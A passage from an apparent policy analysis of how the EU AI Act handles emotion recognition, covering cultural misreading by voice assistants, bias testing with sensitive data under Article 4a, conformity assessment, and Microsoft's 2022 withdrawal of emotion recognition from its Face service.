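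The near-total ban proposed in 2021 is a poor fit for AI assistants that respond to users' tone. An assistant that ignored tone would miss sarcasm and misunderstand people. A regulator could forbid a company to store or sell estimates of a user's mood, but it would be much harder to prohibit the user's tone from affecting a model's replies, because nobody may be able to identify the part of the model that estimates mood.

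Conditional use has a different weakness. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, explains that a general-purpose system could count as high-risk unless its documents consistently exclude or limit high-risk uses. The firm calls this a very significant expansion of the rules. It suggests that OpenAI's silence about emotion in its announcement of GPT-Live may not be enough to keep the model out of the category. For most providers, however, the cheapest response would be to forbid emotion recognition in their terms of use. The model would still react to a strained voice the same way, and nobody would have tested whether it reacts correctly to people from different cultures.

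This user is in the best position of the three to contest a misreading. If the assistant starts consoling her, she can tell it that she isn't upset. But this works only if the assistant remembers the correction, and only for errors she can notice. If the assistant misses a reserved user's despair, it will give an ordinary friendly reply, and the user will see nothing to correct.

### Would the conditions catch the error?

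The EU relies on providers and deployers to find cultural errors in software that reads the emotions of callers and of some assistant users. A useful test would include people like those whose emotions the software will read, compare the software's readings with what they said they felt, and report results for each cultural group.

Article 13 of the Act requires a provider to tell deployers how its system performs on the specific groups for whom it is intended, but only "when appropriate", and the Act doesn't specify which groups. A provider could report no gap between men and women and sell the system in ten countries without comparing its performance across them.

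The EU AI Act does not require a comparison with people's own reports of their emotions. The closest provision is Article 10, which covers how providers collect and prepare their data and requires them to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A provider that took this seriously would have to admit that its labels record the emotions annotators perceive. An authority could then ask why the provider's advertising mentions how customers feel. This seems to be the best legal basis for challenging annotators' labels, but it depends on an official who understands the difference between perceived and felt emotion.

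An independent assessor might also raise the question of cultural misreading. The EDPB and EDPS wanted outside bodies to assess high-risk systems in general before companies could sell them. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets most providers assess their own systems, but providers of biometric systems, including emotion recognition, need an outside assessor unless they have fully applied official standards or common specifications. The relevant standards are late, so this rule is stricter now than it will be once they exist. After that, assessments may not cover cultural misreading unless the standards mention culture or self-report.

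The two bodies also warned in 2021 that a provider can't always foresee every use of its system, so the organisation that uses it should make its own, more detailed assessment. This is particularly true of culture, because the bank knows who its customers are and the supplier may not. The Act requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but the duty falls mainly on public bodies and companies that provide public services, so the bank could probably avoid it for its voice assistant. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, Amnesty International and other groups welcome the survival of these assessments but warn that deployers might substitute a data protection assessment, which tends to concentrate on security.

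Outside researchers will also find it hard to check. Providers who decide that their system is exempt from the high-risk rules, even though it operates in a high-risk area, must still enter it in a public EU database. But according to EDRi, they no longer have to list the countries where they sell it or their reasons for the exemption. The database would therefore not show whether a classifier trained on actors in Toronto is on sale in Portugal.

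### Using sensitive data to find bias

A bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnic origin can't tell whether its assistant misses frustration more often in one ethnic group than in another. Privacy law restricts collecting this data because companies can use it to discriminate, but the restriction can also hide discrimination. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, studied the Act's original attempt to resolve this conflict between data protection and non-discrimination law.

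The newer version, Article 4a of the EU AI Act, sets the conditions on which companies may use such data:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data, protects it with strong security measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and controls who can see it.
- It doesn't pass the data to anyone else.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
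- It records why it needed the data.

Keeping the data in one place creates a practical problem for the bank, because it has the customers and its supplier has the model. The bank can't send the supplier a list of calls marked with each caller's ethnic origin. It could run the comparison itself and pass on only group-level results, such as the model's sensitivity for each group, but then it needs staff who can do this. Because the data must be deleted, the bank may also have to collect it again after the supplier updates the model.

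Article 4a gives deployers permission to look for bias, but its second paragraph, which covers them, "does not create any obligation" to do so. A bank that tests its assistant may discover unfair treatment of some customers that it would then have to explain, which gives it a reason not to test. The permission will therefore mostly help companies that already want to know whether their systems are biased.

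According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and EDPS advised in January 2026 that such uses should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. EDRi objects that the permission will make it normal to use sensitive data in AI development. It also argues that replacing names with codes gives people little protection because AI tools can now re-identify them. It is most critical of the permission for systems outside the high-risk category, whose makers are exempt from most of the Act's other duties and so receive little supervision.

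Sensitive data on ethnic origin would solve only part of the problem of cultural misreading. Ethnic origin is a poor guide to upbringing, and it doesn't show how a person felt. A bank that linked every recorded call to the caller's ethnic origin would still have no record of which polite callers were annoyed.

Volunteers could supply both kinds of information by saying where they grew up and how they felt after each call, and the GDPR allows companies to use sensitive data with a person's explicit consent. The obstacle is cost. A reliable comparison needs about 1,750 people per group, so a test of five cultural groups would need about 8,750. Paying each person only €5 would cost about €44,000, more than the Commission's highest estimate of the full cost of compliance for some high-risk systems. Few companies will pay for such tests voluntarily, so a regulator who wants them would have to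 require them explicitly.

### Microsoft's own limits

A provider can also restrict itself, as Microsoft did when it withdrew emotion recognition from its Face service in June 2022. The feature closed to new customers immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Microsoft explained that its work with internal and outside researchers had raised questions about privacy, the lack of agreement on what "emotions" are, and whether such readings hold across regions and demographic groups.

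Microsoft's reasons were weak science and intrusion, not unequal power, so it withdrew emotion recognition from all customers in every sector. It also withdrew smile detection, which the EU's definition of emotion recognition doesn't cover. Under the AI Act, an employer may still count smiles. Microsoft's broader withdrawal makes sense if the worry is what customers will do with the output, since a company can easily treat a smile score as a happiness score.

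The company kept the technology for a few controlled accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. This is close to the health exception that the EDPB and EDPS wanted. The app doesn't read polite smiles any better than the old service did, but its mistakes do less damage. A blind woman who is told that her neighbour is smiling can interpret the smile from what she knows of him and their conversation, and can ask him if she is unsure. The neighbour, however, has not agreed to have his expression read.

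Voluntary limits bind only the company that sets them, and only for as long as it chooses. Other companies kept selling emotion recognition after Microsoft restricted its own in 2022, and general-purpose models now make that restriction easy to get around.

Still, Microsoft placed the burden of proof better than the AI Act does for callers. It withdrew the general service when it found that it couldn't support the underlying claim, and kept the uses it thought it could justify. The Act will let a company read callers' emotions once the paperwork is complete, leaving others to discover that the readings are wrong for customers from a particular country. A better rule would forbid companies to act on callers' inferred emotions until someone had published a proper test on similar people, with an exception for research so that those tests could go ahead. The workplace ban should remain even for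 tools that pass such a test, because employees still couldn't refuse them.
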